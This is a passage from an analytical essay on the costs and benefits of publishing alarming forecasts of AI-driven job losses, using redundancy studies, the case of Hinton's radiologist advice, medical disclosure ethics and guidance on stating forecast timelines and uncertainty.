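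A layoff notice also comes with a date, usually less than a year away, and the obvious response is to look for another job while the old one still pays. A five-year forecast gives a support worker no such date. It may also cover the jobs she would move to, and she could worry for all five years.

Five years' warning gives workers time to do things that 12 weeks' notice doesn't, such as build up savings, take a degree or move into a different occupation. Forecasts are therefore most useful for slow decisions, especially for choosing a career. Anyone deciding whether to publish one has to discount the British and Swedish gains heavily, because they come from workers who left jobs that really were ending.

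### Worry, savings and training

Bargain and colleagues' Australian data include a kind of false alarm, in which people saw a chance of losing their job at one interview but had not lost it by the next. At the second interview, their mental health was 0.19 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Most had not been very alarmed, since those who saw any chance put it at roughly 20% on average. But the German panel also suggests that most of the harm ends with the worry. One year of worry there left a lasting loss only about twice as large as the Australian one, in standard deviations.

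Cutting spending is also partly reversible. If the support worker gives up a holiday to build up savings, she still has the money when the alarm proves false. People with no money to spare have worse options. In the Australian data, those who ate out less, pawned or sold belongings, or asked for financial help had worse mental health, though money trouble may have caused both these actions and the worse mental health.

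Money and time spent on training are harder to recover. Telling German workers in exposed occupations about their exposure made them about five percentage points more likely to plan a change of occupation. If the support worker spends two years of evenings on a course and her old job survives, she has lost the fees and the time unless the new skills prove useful anyway. Someone who avoids a career at 22 because of a mistaken forecast may lose far more, since turning to it at 32 could mean starting from the beginning.

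### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In the best-known example, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that within five years AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Inside Story quotes him adding, "It might be ten years", and ten years have now passed.

Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about what AI would be able to do and when. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton clarified last year that he had been speaking only about analysing images. The advice also assumed that hospitals would soon want fewer radiologists, which progress in image analysis did not guarantee. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor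 patients and carry out procedures. America's public health insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. And as AI tools helped make scans faster and cheaper, doctors ordered more of them, much as Jevons would have expected. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of radiologists practising in the United States has grown by about 10% over the past decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

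In a 2018 survey at all 17 Canadian medical schools, a sixth of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* Radiology Business' *Rise of AI keeping some medical students away from radiology* shows that this sixth was only 14 people. Fewer than a third of the students interested in radiology thought AI would replace radiologists, but more than two-thirds thought it would reduce demand for them.

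Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* describes a similar survey of 463 American students. Radiology was the first choice of 21.4% when they ignored AI and 17.7% when they considered it, a difference of about 17 people. The fear seems to have faded since. In a recent survey of 401 Canadian students and junior doctors, reported by the imaging company RT Medical, 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty, though 57% said it had some influence.

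These surveys recorded which specialties students said they would choose, which may differ from the ones they applied to. Hinton also isn't responsible for every student who avoided radiology. *Resident Physicians' Perceptions of Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2017 study, notes that the number of first-choice applicants had already been falling for a decade.

His remark did not cause today's shortage either. According to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), American hospitals filled 97.6% of their 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026. That left about 30 empty. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports record interest among medical students and attributes the shortage partly to a lack of federally funded places. When a frightened student chose another specialty, someone else usually took the place, so the false alarm did patients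 little harm. The students who listened gave up a well-paid career in radiology, though they may be just as happy in a field such as cardiology.

The advice to stop training radiologists would have done much more harm if hospitals had taken it. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports 38,306 practising American radiologists in 2022 and a yearly intake of between 1,090 and 1,449 trainees since 2010. Training takes five or six years. If the intake had stopped in 2017, a country that already has too few radiologists would by now be missing about five years' worth of new ones, or some 6,000 people, nearly a sixth of the profession. Closing a training programme does damage that takes years to repair, whereas another applicant can replace a student who heeds a bad forecast.

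If Hinton had been right about demand, his warning would have spared students years of training for work that was about to disappear. Radiology is only one case, and people retell it because the forecast failed. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, but only as long as AI can't do all of their tasks. The support worker has less protection than a radiologist, since no insurance rule requires a licensed human to answer the phone.

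### Young mathematicians in autumn 2026

Experts can also be wrong when they offer reassurance. In February, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that mathematics was "quite 'safe'", because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. He was talking about mathematics rather than mathematicians' jobs, but a student could easily have taken comfort from it. In May, a language model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. By September, AI had also produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

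Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months. Almost all replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions.

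The mathematicians were not reacting to a single forecast of what AI would do, as the medical students had been. They had watched it do part of their job, but they had also been reading essays and declarations about a crisis in their field, and the survey question did not cover why their plans had changed or by how much. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check.

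Some respondents gave reasons in their written answers. One feared that a university would rather buy a professor $2,000 worth of AI than pay a postdoc $40,000 a year. Another might leave even if the jobs survived, because using AI as much as possible would take the pleasure out of the work. A third planned to continue in mathematics but be ready to change careers, which would do little harm if the alarm turned out to be false. Withholding forecasts would not have spared these people much worry, since the results were public. One of them asked institutions for "guidance instead of platitudes".

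The examples of the medical students and mathematicians don't support Huang's claim that doom rhetoric could scare young people away from college, because the medical students were choosing between specialties and the mathematicians already had degrees. A drop in computer science enrolment wouldn't be enough to confirm it either. Students also avoid subjects whose graduates struggle to find work, and employers have been hiring fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI.

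## Deciding whether to publish, soften or withhold a forecast

Someone who holds an alarming forecast can first estimate how it will affect readers' health, then add its effects on income and public policy. Next, they can ask whether they have a duty to speak or keep quiet regardless of the combined effect. They can then choose whether to publish the forecast as it stands, improve it, delay it, soften it or withhold it.

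### Cost and gain for each worker reached

For each worker the forecast reaches, the effects on health are:

health cost = r × C × Tc

health gain = p × a × B × Tb

In the cost, r is the share of readers who come to expect job loss because of the forecast, C is the rise in their risk of severe distress, and Tc is the number of years it lasts. In the gain, p is the chance that a reader really will lose the job, a is the share of those workers who find other work in time because of the warning, B is the distress they avoid, and Tb is the number of years they avoid it for. Both results are in years of severe distress, so the forecast improves health overall if:

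p × Tb > (r × C × Tc) ÷ (a × B)

Miele's study of British redundancies suggests values of 0.11 for C and 0.07 for B. Suppose the distress lasts one year and a is 0.05, which is about how much the German experiment raised workers' plans to retrain. If the forecast convinces one reader in ten (r = 0.10), the harm is 0.011 years of severe distress per worker, or 11 years per 1,000 workers. The gain exceeds this harm only if p × Tb is above about 3.1 years. If the forecast convinces one reader in fifty (r = 0.02), the threshold is about 0.63 years.

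p × Tb cannot reach a threshold of 3.1 years. Miele found that the distress caused by redundancy had gone a year later, and that the benefit of moving in time lasted one survey year longer, so Tb is about two years at best. Even if every reader were certain to lose their job, p × Tb would be only about two years. With r at 0.02 the threshold is lower, but p, the chance of job loss, still has to be above 31% to reach it.

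The most doubtful input is a. A value of 0.05 is generous, because it counts every extra plan to retrain as a successful move to another job. Suppose instead that only the readers who come to expect job loss act, and that the warning helps one in ten of them avoid unemployment, as in Britain. Then a is a tenth of r, and the threshold is almost 16 years however many people the forecast convinces. To do better, a forecast has to get people to act without convincing them that they will lose their jobs. That is possible, since people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

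### Income, public policy and a narrower audience

The table compares three ways of issuing a warning to 1,000 workers. In all three, a is 0.05 and Tb is two years. The values of r and p are illustrations, not estimates. The extra pay is based on Miele's figure of £1,428 a month before tax for workers who moved in time.

| | Alarming, sent to everyone | Calmer, sent to everyone | Calmer, sent to workers at high risk |
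|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who come to expect job loss (r) | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of losing the job (p) | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Years of severe distress caused | 11 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Years of severe distress avoided | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Extra pay in the first year | £171,000 | £171,000 | £428,000 |

Judged on health alone, only the warning to workers at high risk is worth sending, but counting income can change that. The alarming version adds 9.6 years of severe distress and £171,000 in income, so it would be worthwhile for someone who thinks a year of severe distress is less bad than losing about £18,000. The calmer version sent to everyone adds over £200,000 in income for each added year of severe distress, and most people would probably accept that trade.

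Part of the extra pay goes to the state. Miele estimates that the average worker who became unemployed cost the Treasury £4,147 in lost tax and about £6,200 in benefits over the first year, and that moving in time would have avoided close to 90% of the benefits. These sums overlap with the extra pay, so adding them to it would count some of the money twice. The pay figure also covers only the people who move. If the support worker takes a vacancy that another displaced worker would have filled, the warning changes who is unemployed without changing the total.

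A forecast can also help people who never read it, by getting a government to act. Suppose the calmer version reaches a million workers, of whom 200,000 will lose their jobs, and adds 800 years of severe distress overall. A public job-placement scheme that moved a quarter of the 200,000 into new work in time would avoid about 7,000 years of such distress. The forecast would offset its harm to health if it raised the chance of such a scheme by 11 percentage points. The alarming version adds 9,600 years, which is more than the scheme would avoid even if the forecast made it certain. There is little evidence that forecasts have this much influence. Menon and Zhang's readers did not want more help from the government, whatever date they saw, though officials may respond to a forecast without waiting for voters.

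Narrowing the audience works by raising p, and there is room to raise it. Among the Australians Bargain and colleagues followed, 35% of those who lost a job had put the chance at zero when last asked, while 37% of those who never lost one had seen some chance of it. A forecaster who could tell these groups apart would warn only the first. Nobody can yet do this well for AI job losses, because a job's exposure to AI doesn't show which employers will lay people off. Readers will also find a warning about their own job harder to dismiss, so r would probably rise along with p.

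### Why the redundancy figures may not carry over

Readers of a national forecast are probably more like the worried workers in the German panel, whose mental health fell by an eighth of a standard deviation, than Miele's workers, whose mental health fell by a third of a standard deviation. If severe distress is lower in the same proportion, C is about 0.04 and the threshold for an alarming forecast falls from 3.1 years to just over one year.

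The Australian results cast doubt on both sides of the calculation. They suggest that C partly measures the effects of working in a failing firm, and that a warning may protect nobody. Among people who stayed out of work, the quarterly falls over the two years around the job loss added up to 14.7 points for those who had seen no chance of losing their job and 14.4 for those who had. Bargain and colleagues stress that their method describes what happened to people and doesn't isolate causes. Their results therefore can't refute the British figures, but they are a good reason not to rely on those figures.

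A five-year forecast could also make Tc, the time a reader stays convinced, much longer than a year. A calm forecast that convinces one reader in fifty for five years does as much psychological harm as an alarming one that convinces one in ten for one year.

Amodei's warning may also distress different people. Miele found that the distress of expecting redundancy was worst among the well paid, graduates, people in mid-career and those with a mortgage. Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs, and the young people who hold them have less income to lose but more years of work ahead to worry about.

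These inputs are too uncertain for the calculation to settle whether a forecast should be published. It is more useful for comparing two versions of the same forecast, because C and B are likely to be about the same for both. The better version gets more people to act for each person it frightens.

### The case for candour

A forecaster who accepts that a warning will do some harm may still think people ought to have it. One argument is that adults have a right to plan their own lives, and so are entitled to information that bears on their largest decisions. For example, the prospects of a woman's occupation affect whether she should take a 25-year mortgage, and someone who withholds that information makes part of the decision for her.

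One objection is that she is entitled to facts, but a forecast is an opinion about the future. If the forecast is wrong, she plans worse than she would have without it, like the medical students who gave up radiology. This is a good objection to publishing a bare number, but it is weaker when the evidence is published too, because she can then judge how much weight to give the forecast.

Another argument for publishing concerns democracy. Governments need years to build a system of wage insurance or expand their colleges, and ministers seldom spend years on a problem that voters have not heard of. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public about AI risk, add that when voters rank an issue low, officials and lobbyists mostly decide what happens. If a company briefed ministers only in private, it could spare everyone else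 the worry, but outsiders could not check its figures or object to its remedies, and the company would have a stake in both.

Candour also protects trust. If a company hides a bad finding and a journalist finds out, people will have less reason to believe the company when it later says that other workers are safe. False alarms damage trust too, as Hinton found after his forecast about radiologists. But an honest mistake is easier to defend than concealment, because the forecaster can show what they knew at the time and doesn't have to explain why they hid something.

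The last argument, which applies only to those who build the technology, is that people who create a danger have a duty to warn those it could harm, especially if they know more about it than anyone else. Amodei appealed to such a duty. In *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, Romero (2025) replied that "telling me you're going to kill me is of little comfort" and that a company that expects to do this much damage has a duty to avoid it or at least compensate for it.

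Romero is right that a company doesn't meet its duty to workers just by issuing a warning. The company could reply that if it stopped, its competitors would displace the same workers, but that answers only the demand to stop, not the demand to compensate. Romero's point isn't a reason for withholding forecasts, though, because people can't claim compensation for a harm they don't know is coming, and a government can't design a compensation scheme without some idea of the harm's size.

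### Why silence can give the news away

People may guess a withheld finding from the silence, even if nobody leaks it. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, asked how much a policymaker should tell an ill-informed citizen when beliefs themselves affect how people feel. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, explained the model using a doctor whose patient faces an operation. The doctor knows whether the risk is low or high, while the patient initially thinks the two are equally likely. The doctor cares only about the patient's welfare and can prove whatever he tells her.

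Let q be the patient's belief that the risk is low. If she would rather not know, her feelings while she waits are:

feelings = h × q − k × (q − ½)²

The number h is how much hope improves the reluctant patient's feelings, and k is how much she dislikes being sure. If h and k are both 2 and she knows nothing, q is ½ and her feelings are at 1. Good news takes q to 1 and her feelings to 1.5, while bad news takes q to 0 and her feelings to −0.5. The average is 0.5, which is lower than 1, so she is better off not knowing. For a patient who wants to know, the minus sign becomes a plus.

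But the doctor can't keep her in that state. A kind doctor tells her good news, because it lifts her feelings from 1 to 1.5. She knows this, so if he says nothing she concludes that the news is bad, and her feelings fall to −0.5 anyway. The doctor therefore ends up telling every patient everything, including those who would rather not know.

If an AI company publishes every reassuring study of the labour market, people will come to expect good news every quarter and will take a missed quarter as a warning.

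Two changes make the model more like forecasting. In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi lets the expert sometimes have nothing to report. The expert then reveals good news and conceals bad news, because the listener can't tell whether a silent expert is hiding something. Kőszegi also gives the listener a decision to make. The expert may then reveal very bad news too, because a listener who didn't know it would make a serious mistake, but still hide moderately bad news. A company can hide a moderately bad result about call centres in the same way if the public doesn't know whether its researchers have studied them.

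Kőszegi also examines how experts soften bad news. An expert who can't prove what she knows can only make a recommendation, and she tends to recommend what people do when the news is good. A doctor might recommend fighting an advanced cancer to keep up the patient's hopes. The patient knows that doctors do this and discounts the advice, so it gives less comfort and still leads to worse treatment. The more weight doctors give to patients' feelings, the worse patients feel on average. Kőszegi suggests that the expert publicly commit to a rule about what to do in each situation. A forecaster could announce the dates of future reports and publish on those dates whatever the results are.

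The analogy fails in three ways. The support worker has decisions to make, unlike Caplin and Leahy's patient. Their doctor knows the risk for certain and can prove it, which no forecaster can do. The doctor also speaks to one patient who hears from nobody else, whereas a worker who has read ten other forecasts that week can infer little from a single company's silence.

The biggest difference is in what the expert wants. Kőszegi's results require only that the expert prefers to give good news, whether out of kindness or for another reason. That would include a chipmaker whose sales depend on public calm, but not an AI company that advertises its product by saying how many people it could replace, or a campaigner who needs the public to be afraid. If the AI company or the campaigner goes quiet, it is probably because they had nothing alarming to report.

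### What doctors tell patients

Doctors used to conceal far more from patients than they do now. Fifty years ago, they commonly didn't tell patients that a cancer was terminal, according to *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025). Until 2014, British doctors normally didn't tell patients about a decision not to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Today the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, lets them withhold relevant information only in exceptional circumstances, when they think sharing it would cause serious harm and not just upset the patient.

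It is less clear whether patients suffer from knowing the truth. *Accurate prognostic awareness is associated with increased emotional distress in Latino patients*, a survey of 201 people with advanced cancer in Chile, found that the half who knew their cancer was incurable were more distressed and depressed than the rest. *Cancer patients' awareness of extent of disease*, a survey of 195 people with stage 4 cancer, found no link between knowing how far the disease had spread and psychological illness, and those who knew reported better social well-being. Participants in both surveys were questioned only once. Sicker patients may be both better informed and more distressed, so the Chilean result doesn't show that knowing caused the distress.

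A displacement forecast is less like a terminal diagnosis than like a doctor saying that a headache is probably harmless but might not be. Cox and Fritz study this kind of uncertainty. In one experiment, people watched videos in which a doctor said either more or less about what remained uncertain. Cox (2024) estimates that 64% of the population would prefer the doctor who said more (margin of error 55 to 73%), even though that doctor worried viewers slightly more. Trust in the doctor did not differ significantly, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a patient discovers that a doctor has hidden something. Viewers' comments in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients* show that the fuller account frightened some people and reassured others, who took it as a sign that the doctor had been thorough.

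Seriously ill patients differ just as much in what they want to know. In *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness*, Etkind, Weetman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 205 studies and found that people usually welcome openness, but some don't want to know. A few of the studies suggest that older, more anxious or less educated people more often feel this way, though the reviewers warn doctors against assuming it. Doctors can ask patients what they already know and how much more they would like to hear.

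The most serious weakness of the medical analogy is that a forecaster can't ask a million readers how much they want to know, and much of good medical practice depends on the answer. A doctor has also examined the patient and has records of thousands of people who had the same disease, while a forecaster has never met the support worker and has no earlier wave of AI like this one to learn from. Unlike a prognosis for a tumour, a published job forecast could also influence the outcome, because employers read forecasts about their own staff.

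### The case for restraint

Cox and Fritz dispute that distress is always a harm, an assumption behind the obvious argument for withholding a frightening forecast. They follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which an event harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. Worry that sends a patient back to the doctor in time leaves her better off. Worry harms her if it is out of proportion to the risk, seriously disrupts her life, or concerns something she can do nothing about. By this standard, a month of worry that leads the support worker to save three months' pay might do her no harm overall, but five years of dread with no plan would certainly harm her.

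Silence may not prevent the distress either. Patients look up their symptoms at home, and workers can see for themselves what the software does.

A more serious argument is that forecasts of AI displacement are still largely guesses, and nobody should frighten people with a guess. But weak evidence is just as poor a basis for reassurance. Cox and Fritz describe research on missed cancers in which patients had taken an early diagnosis of something harmless as final, not realising that the doctor was still unsure. Someone who reads that unemployment is 4% and nothing has happened could make the same mistake. Many doctors deal with this by saying what they think is most likely, admitting that they could be wrong, and listing the symptoms that should bring the patient back. A forecaster can do the same, for example by telling support workers to reconsider their risk if their employer stops replacing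 people who leave. Cox and Fritz acknowledge that research hasn't yet shown whether such advice gets patients to return.

A forecast could also help to bring about what it predicts. If an insurer reads that half its support jobs will be gone by 2030, it may stop recruiting now, and the jobs disappear whether or not the software ever works. Suppose 10% of support jobs would go if nobody published anything, and that every 10 points in a published forecast lead employers to cut another 2% of the jobs. A forecast of 10% then produces a loss of 12%. A forecast of 12.5% comes exactly true:

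10 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 12.5

The forecaster looks perfectly accurate, though a fifth of the loss was the forecast's own doing.

A forecast can also reduce the losses it predicts. Suppose 15% of jobs would be lost without a forecast, and every 10 percentage points of predicted losses lead governments and workers to save 5% of all jobs. A forecast of 10% then comes true, and critics can say the loss was never going to be large. If a forecast fails because people acted on it, it looks the same afterwards as one that was wrong from the start.

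Researchers don't yet know which effect is stronger. The managers in Merritt and colleagues' study became less inclined to hire and to adopt AI, while the German tax advisers posted as many vacancies as before. Employers can buy a private forecast from a consultant, so withholding a public one would keep the information only from their staff.

The last and best argument for restraint is that a warning distresses some readers who can't act on it. A single parent with no savings and no other employer within an hour's travel, for example, may have few options. This argument fits what Cox and Fritz say about harmful worry, and the calculation supports it too, since if *a* is zero, a forecast can do only harm to its readers' health. But someone who can't change jobs may still be able to avoid a new debt. A forecast that frightens people who can't help themselves may also still be worth publishing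 if it leads others to help them, which is a reason to address it to governments and employers as well as workers.

### Speakers who gain from fear or calm

Anthropic and Nvidia are each likely to find one set of these arguments more convincing than the other because of their commercial interests. Forecasters outside the companies have interests too, since frightening numbers get more attention than dull ones. A fair test for any forecaster is whether they would have published the opposite result with the same prominence. Outsiders can rarely tell unless the forecaster promised, before seeing the result, to publish it.

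Some campaigners openly want to use fear of job losses. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages about AI. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children, and messages about human extinction ranked lowest. The paper recommends building campaigns on such everyday worries to create public demand for rules that would reduce AI risks, including catastrophic ones.

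The test measured which messages people preferred, but not how many would sign a petition or how the messages affected their sleep. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A campaign could therefore frighten them without prompting the political action it was meant to produce.

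Campaigners can honestly choose, from several true warnings, the one people will listen to. But the authors count themselves among people who were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and what they want from the public may do little for someone about to lose her job. Suppose the support worker signs a petition for safety tests on the most powerful models. The tests might well be a good idea, but they won't help her pay her rent. In the terms of the calculation, the campaign has raised r and left a unchanged. Campaigners who use fear of job loss should at least ask for something that would help the people they frighten, such as wage insurance, and say openly what else they want.

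### Withholding, delaying, softening and improving

Suppose an AI company finds in testing that an unreleased system can settle 80% of disputed insurance claims without human help. Its economists think this could displace about a third of support workers within four years, but they aren't confident.

*Withholding* means never publishing the finding. The General Medical Council's rule is a sensible standard because it allows withholding only when disclosure would cause serious harm, which means more than upsetting someone. A forecast about a whole occupation will rarely meet that standard. Forecasters can still decline to publish a number with almost no evidence behind it, because they have no duty to share a guess they wouldn't use for their own planning.

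*Delaying* means publishing later, for a stated reason and on a stated date. A delay with no end date amounts to withholding. If a second test in six weeks could change the result, waiting for it would do support workers little harm, because they have years to respond, but it would use up half the time available to someone facing dismissal in three months.

*Softening* a forecast means wording it so that readers think the loss is less likely, smaller or later than the forecaster does. If the economists believe that a third of the jobs may go and the company writes that AI will "change the nature of support work", it has softened the forecast. This might spare some readers worry, but they would plan for the wrong future. Once people learn that the company softens forecasts, they will assume its honest reassurances are softened too.

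*Improving* a forecast means changing it so that readers' beliefs come closer to what the evidence supports. The company could say that the 80% refers to claims in a test, that it doesn't know how quickly insurers will adopt the system, and that a third is its economists' best guess. This version will frighten some readers less than the headline figure and others more. A change is an improvement rather than softening if it leads readers to believe what the forecaster believes, whether or not it calms them. A speaker who replaces "half" with "some" is softening the forecast unless he has come to doubt the original figure.

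In this case the company should publish an improved version, and wait for the second test only if it announces the date now. It should send the forecast to insurers and the labour ministry as well as the press, because insurers and the ministry can take steps that are not open to support workers.

The company may also know about specific layoffs. If one of its customers, an insurer, has told it in confidence that 400 people will be dismissed in March, the company should press the insurer to tell them now rather than use that knowledge in a national forecast. Those 400 people would gain more from a warning than any other readers of the forecast.

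## Stating the timeline and its uncertainty

If the company with the claims system says only that "AI could displace about a third of support workers within four years," readers can't tell which country the forecast covers, whether employers would dismiss workers or just stop replacing those who leave, or how confident the economists are.

### What to count

Forecasters can count tasks, vacancies, jobs or unemployed people, and the four figures may differ widely. For example, AI might take over 60% of support workers' tasks at insurance companies, and headlines would probably use that figure. But the insurers might cut 20% of the jobs, all by leaving vacancies unfilled, and unemployment might hardly change if the people who would have filled those jobs found other work.

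Vacancies matter because far more people start jobs each month than get laid off. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million in September. Hiring a tenth fewer people would have reduced the number of jobs by as much as a one-third rise in layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implied. The report's researchers attribute the gap to slower hiring, which a forecast of layoffs alone would have missed, but they caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

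A forecaster should also say whether a figure is gross or net. A gross figure counts everyone who loses a job to AI, while a net figure subtracts the jobs other people gain. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* puts the loss at 10.4 million jobs. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines many people's forecasts, is that total employment will be only about 1% lower in 2030 than in 2025. Both could be right if AI destroys ten million jobs and the economy adds nearly nine million others.

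Even a careful forecaster can change the meaning of a forecast by describing the same number in different words. In June, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs said that about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, would be "reallocated to new positions" over a decade. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that in October Briggs called a similar share "displaced". Unlike "reallocated", "displaced" doesn't imply that the workers have new jobs.

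### How 47% became a prediction

The most famous number in this field measures what technology could do. In *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper published in a journal in 2017, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. A statistical model then extended those judgments to 702 occupations, based on how much each required skills such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. Occupations counted as high risk if the model put their probability of computerisation above 70%.

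The 47% figure was the share of workers in occupations that computers could probably take over at some point, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne wrote that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would be automated. That would have required them to consider wages, the price of the machines, regulation and the jobs that new technology creates.

Many people read the figure as a prediction that half of all jobs would disappear. In *The End of Work Is Near, Isn't It?*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) blame studies of this kind for a public debate that dwells on the jobs technology destroys. Later researchers found that far fewer jobs were at risk. One team put the share at about 9% in the United States, after accounting for differences in the tasks people do within the same occupation.

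American employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). This counts against anyone who announced that half of all jobs would disappear, but not against Frey and Osborne, who did not forecast employment. People could easily confuse exposure with job losses again, because the bureau now ranks occupations by their exposure to AI. TechInformed has had to explain that the ranking doesn't show which jobs will disappear.

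### Whose jobs, and by when

"Support workers" might mean people who answer phones for American insurers, or everyone in the world who deals with customers. The safest choice is a category that a statistical office already counts, because then anyone can check the result. Metaculus uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupations and has decided in advance what to do if the bureau reclassifies them.

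A forecast should give a calendar date, because "within five years" moves forward every time someone repeats it. Amodei's warning of May 2025 ran to May 2030, but a headline in November 2026 repeated the five-year window, which moved the end date to November 2031. Readers would not have noticed the extra year and a half.

A forecaster also has to explain what the date means. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027, and many readers thought its authors expected this to happen by then. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. If the chance of a milestone is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, the most likely year is 2027, but the total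 doesn't pass 50% until 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case, meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving that fast or faster.

### From capability to unemployment

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published a new capability timeline, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

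This forecast has a defined milestone, a date, a probability and a condition, which is more than most job forecasts have. But it concerns what AI will be able to do. For unemployment to rise, employers would still have to adopt the technology and cut enough jobs because of it. The table shows this sequence for Amodei's forecast. The first figure is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and the others are only illustrations.

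| Step | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028, AI can do all entry-level office work | 50% | 50% |
| By May 2030, employers use it for most of that work | 40% | 20% |
| By then, the number of entry-level office jobs has halved | 50% | 10% |
| By then, US unemployment has reached 10% | 50% | 5% |

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

With these numbers, someone can believe there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do any office job before 2028 and still put the chance of 10% unemployment by this route at 5%. That estimate depends heavily on the inputs, though. It rises to 33% if the first step has a 65% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance.

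This method has two weaknesses. First, it covers only one of several routes. Firms may still hire fewer juniors if AI can do just half of a junior's work, and an ordinary recession could bring 10% unemployment without AI. Second, forecasters tend to make the later chances too low because they picture employers adopting today's AI. The second row is about what employers will do once AI can do *all* the work, which should make adoption much more tempting.

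Employment can take years to fall after technology makes the work unnecessary. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, notes that the number of photographic process workers took from 2010 to 2015 to halve, although digital cameras had already made most of their work unnecessary.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists about the later steps directly, giving them three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses customer service agents, paralegals, clerical workers and freelance software engineers, at no greater cost than a human. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios covered only what AI could do, and that regulation or technical problems might delay its use.

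The economists' median forecast for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 61.5% at the start of 2030 if AI progress is slow and 59.3% if it is rapid. The difference is about six million people. That would be a serious loss, about two-thirds as large as the fall in the first months of the pandemic and probably more lasting, but far smaller than the number of people whose work AI could do if progress is rapid. Unemployment rises only to about 6% in that scenario, because many people leave the labour force instead.

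These economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before they could see the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. They gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance. But Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A forecaster who publishes only a capability timeline therefore leaves out the question experts disagree about most.

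### What forecasters expect now

Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* describes a May 2026 poll in which economists were unsure how AI will affect jobs. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected white-collar employment to *grow* by 2% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The table compares forecasts from several groups, but the figures can't be averaged because they measure different things.

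| Forecaster | What the forecast counts | Central figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2026 | US employment in 2030, compared with 2025 | −0.9% | −6.2% to +3.2% (middle half) |
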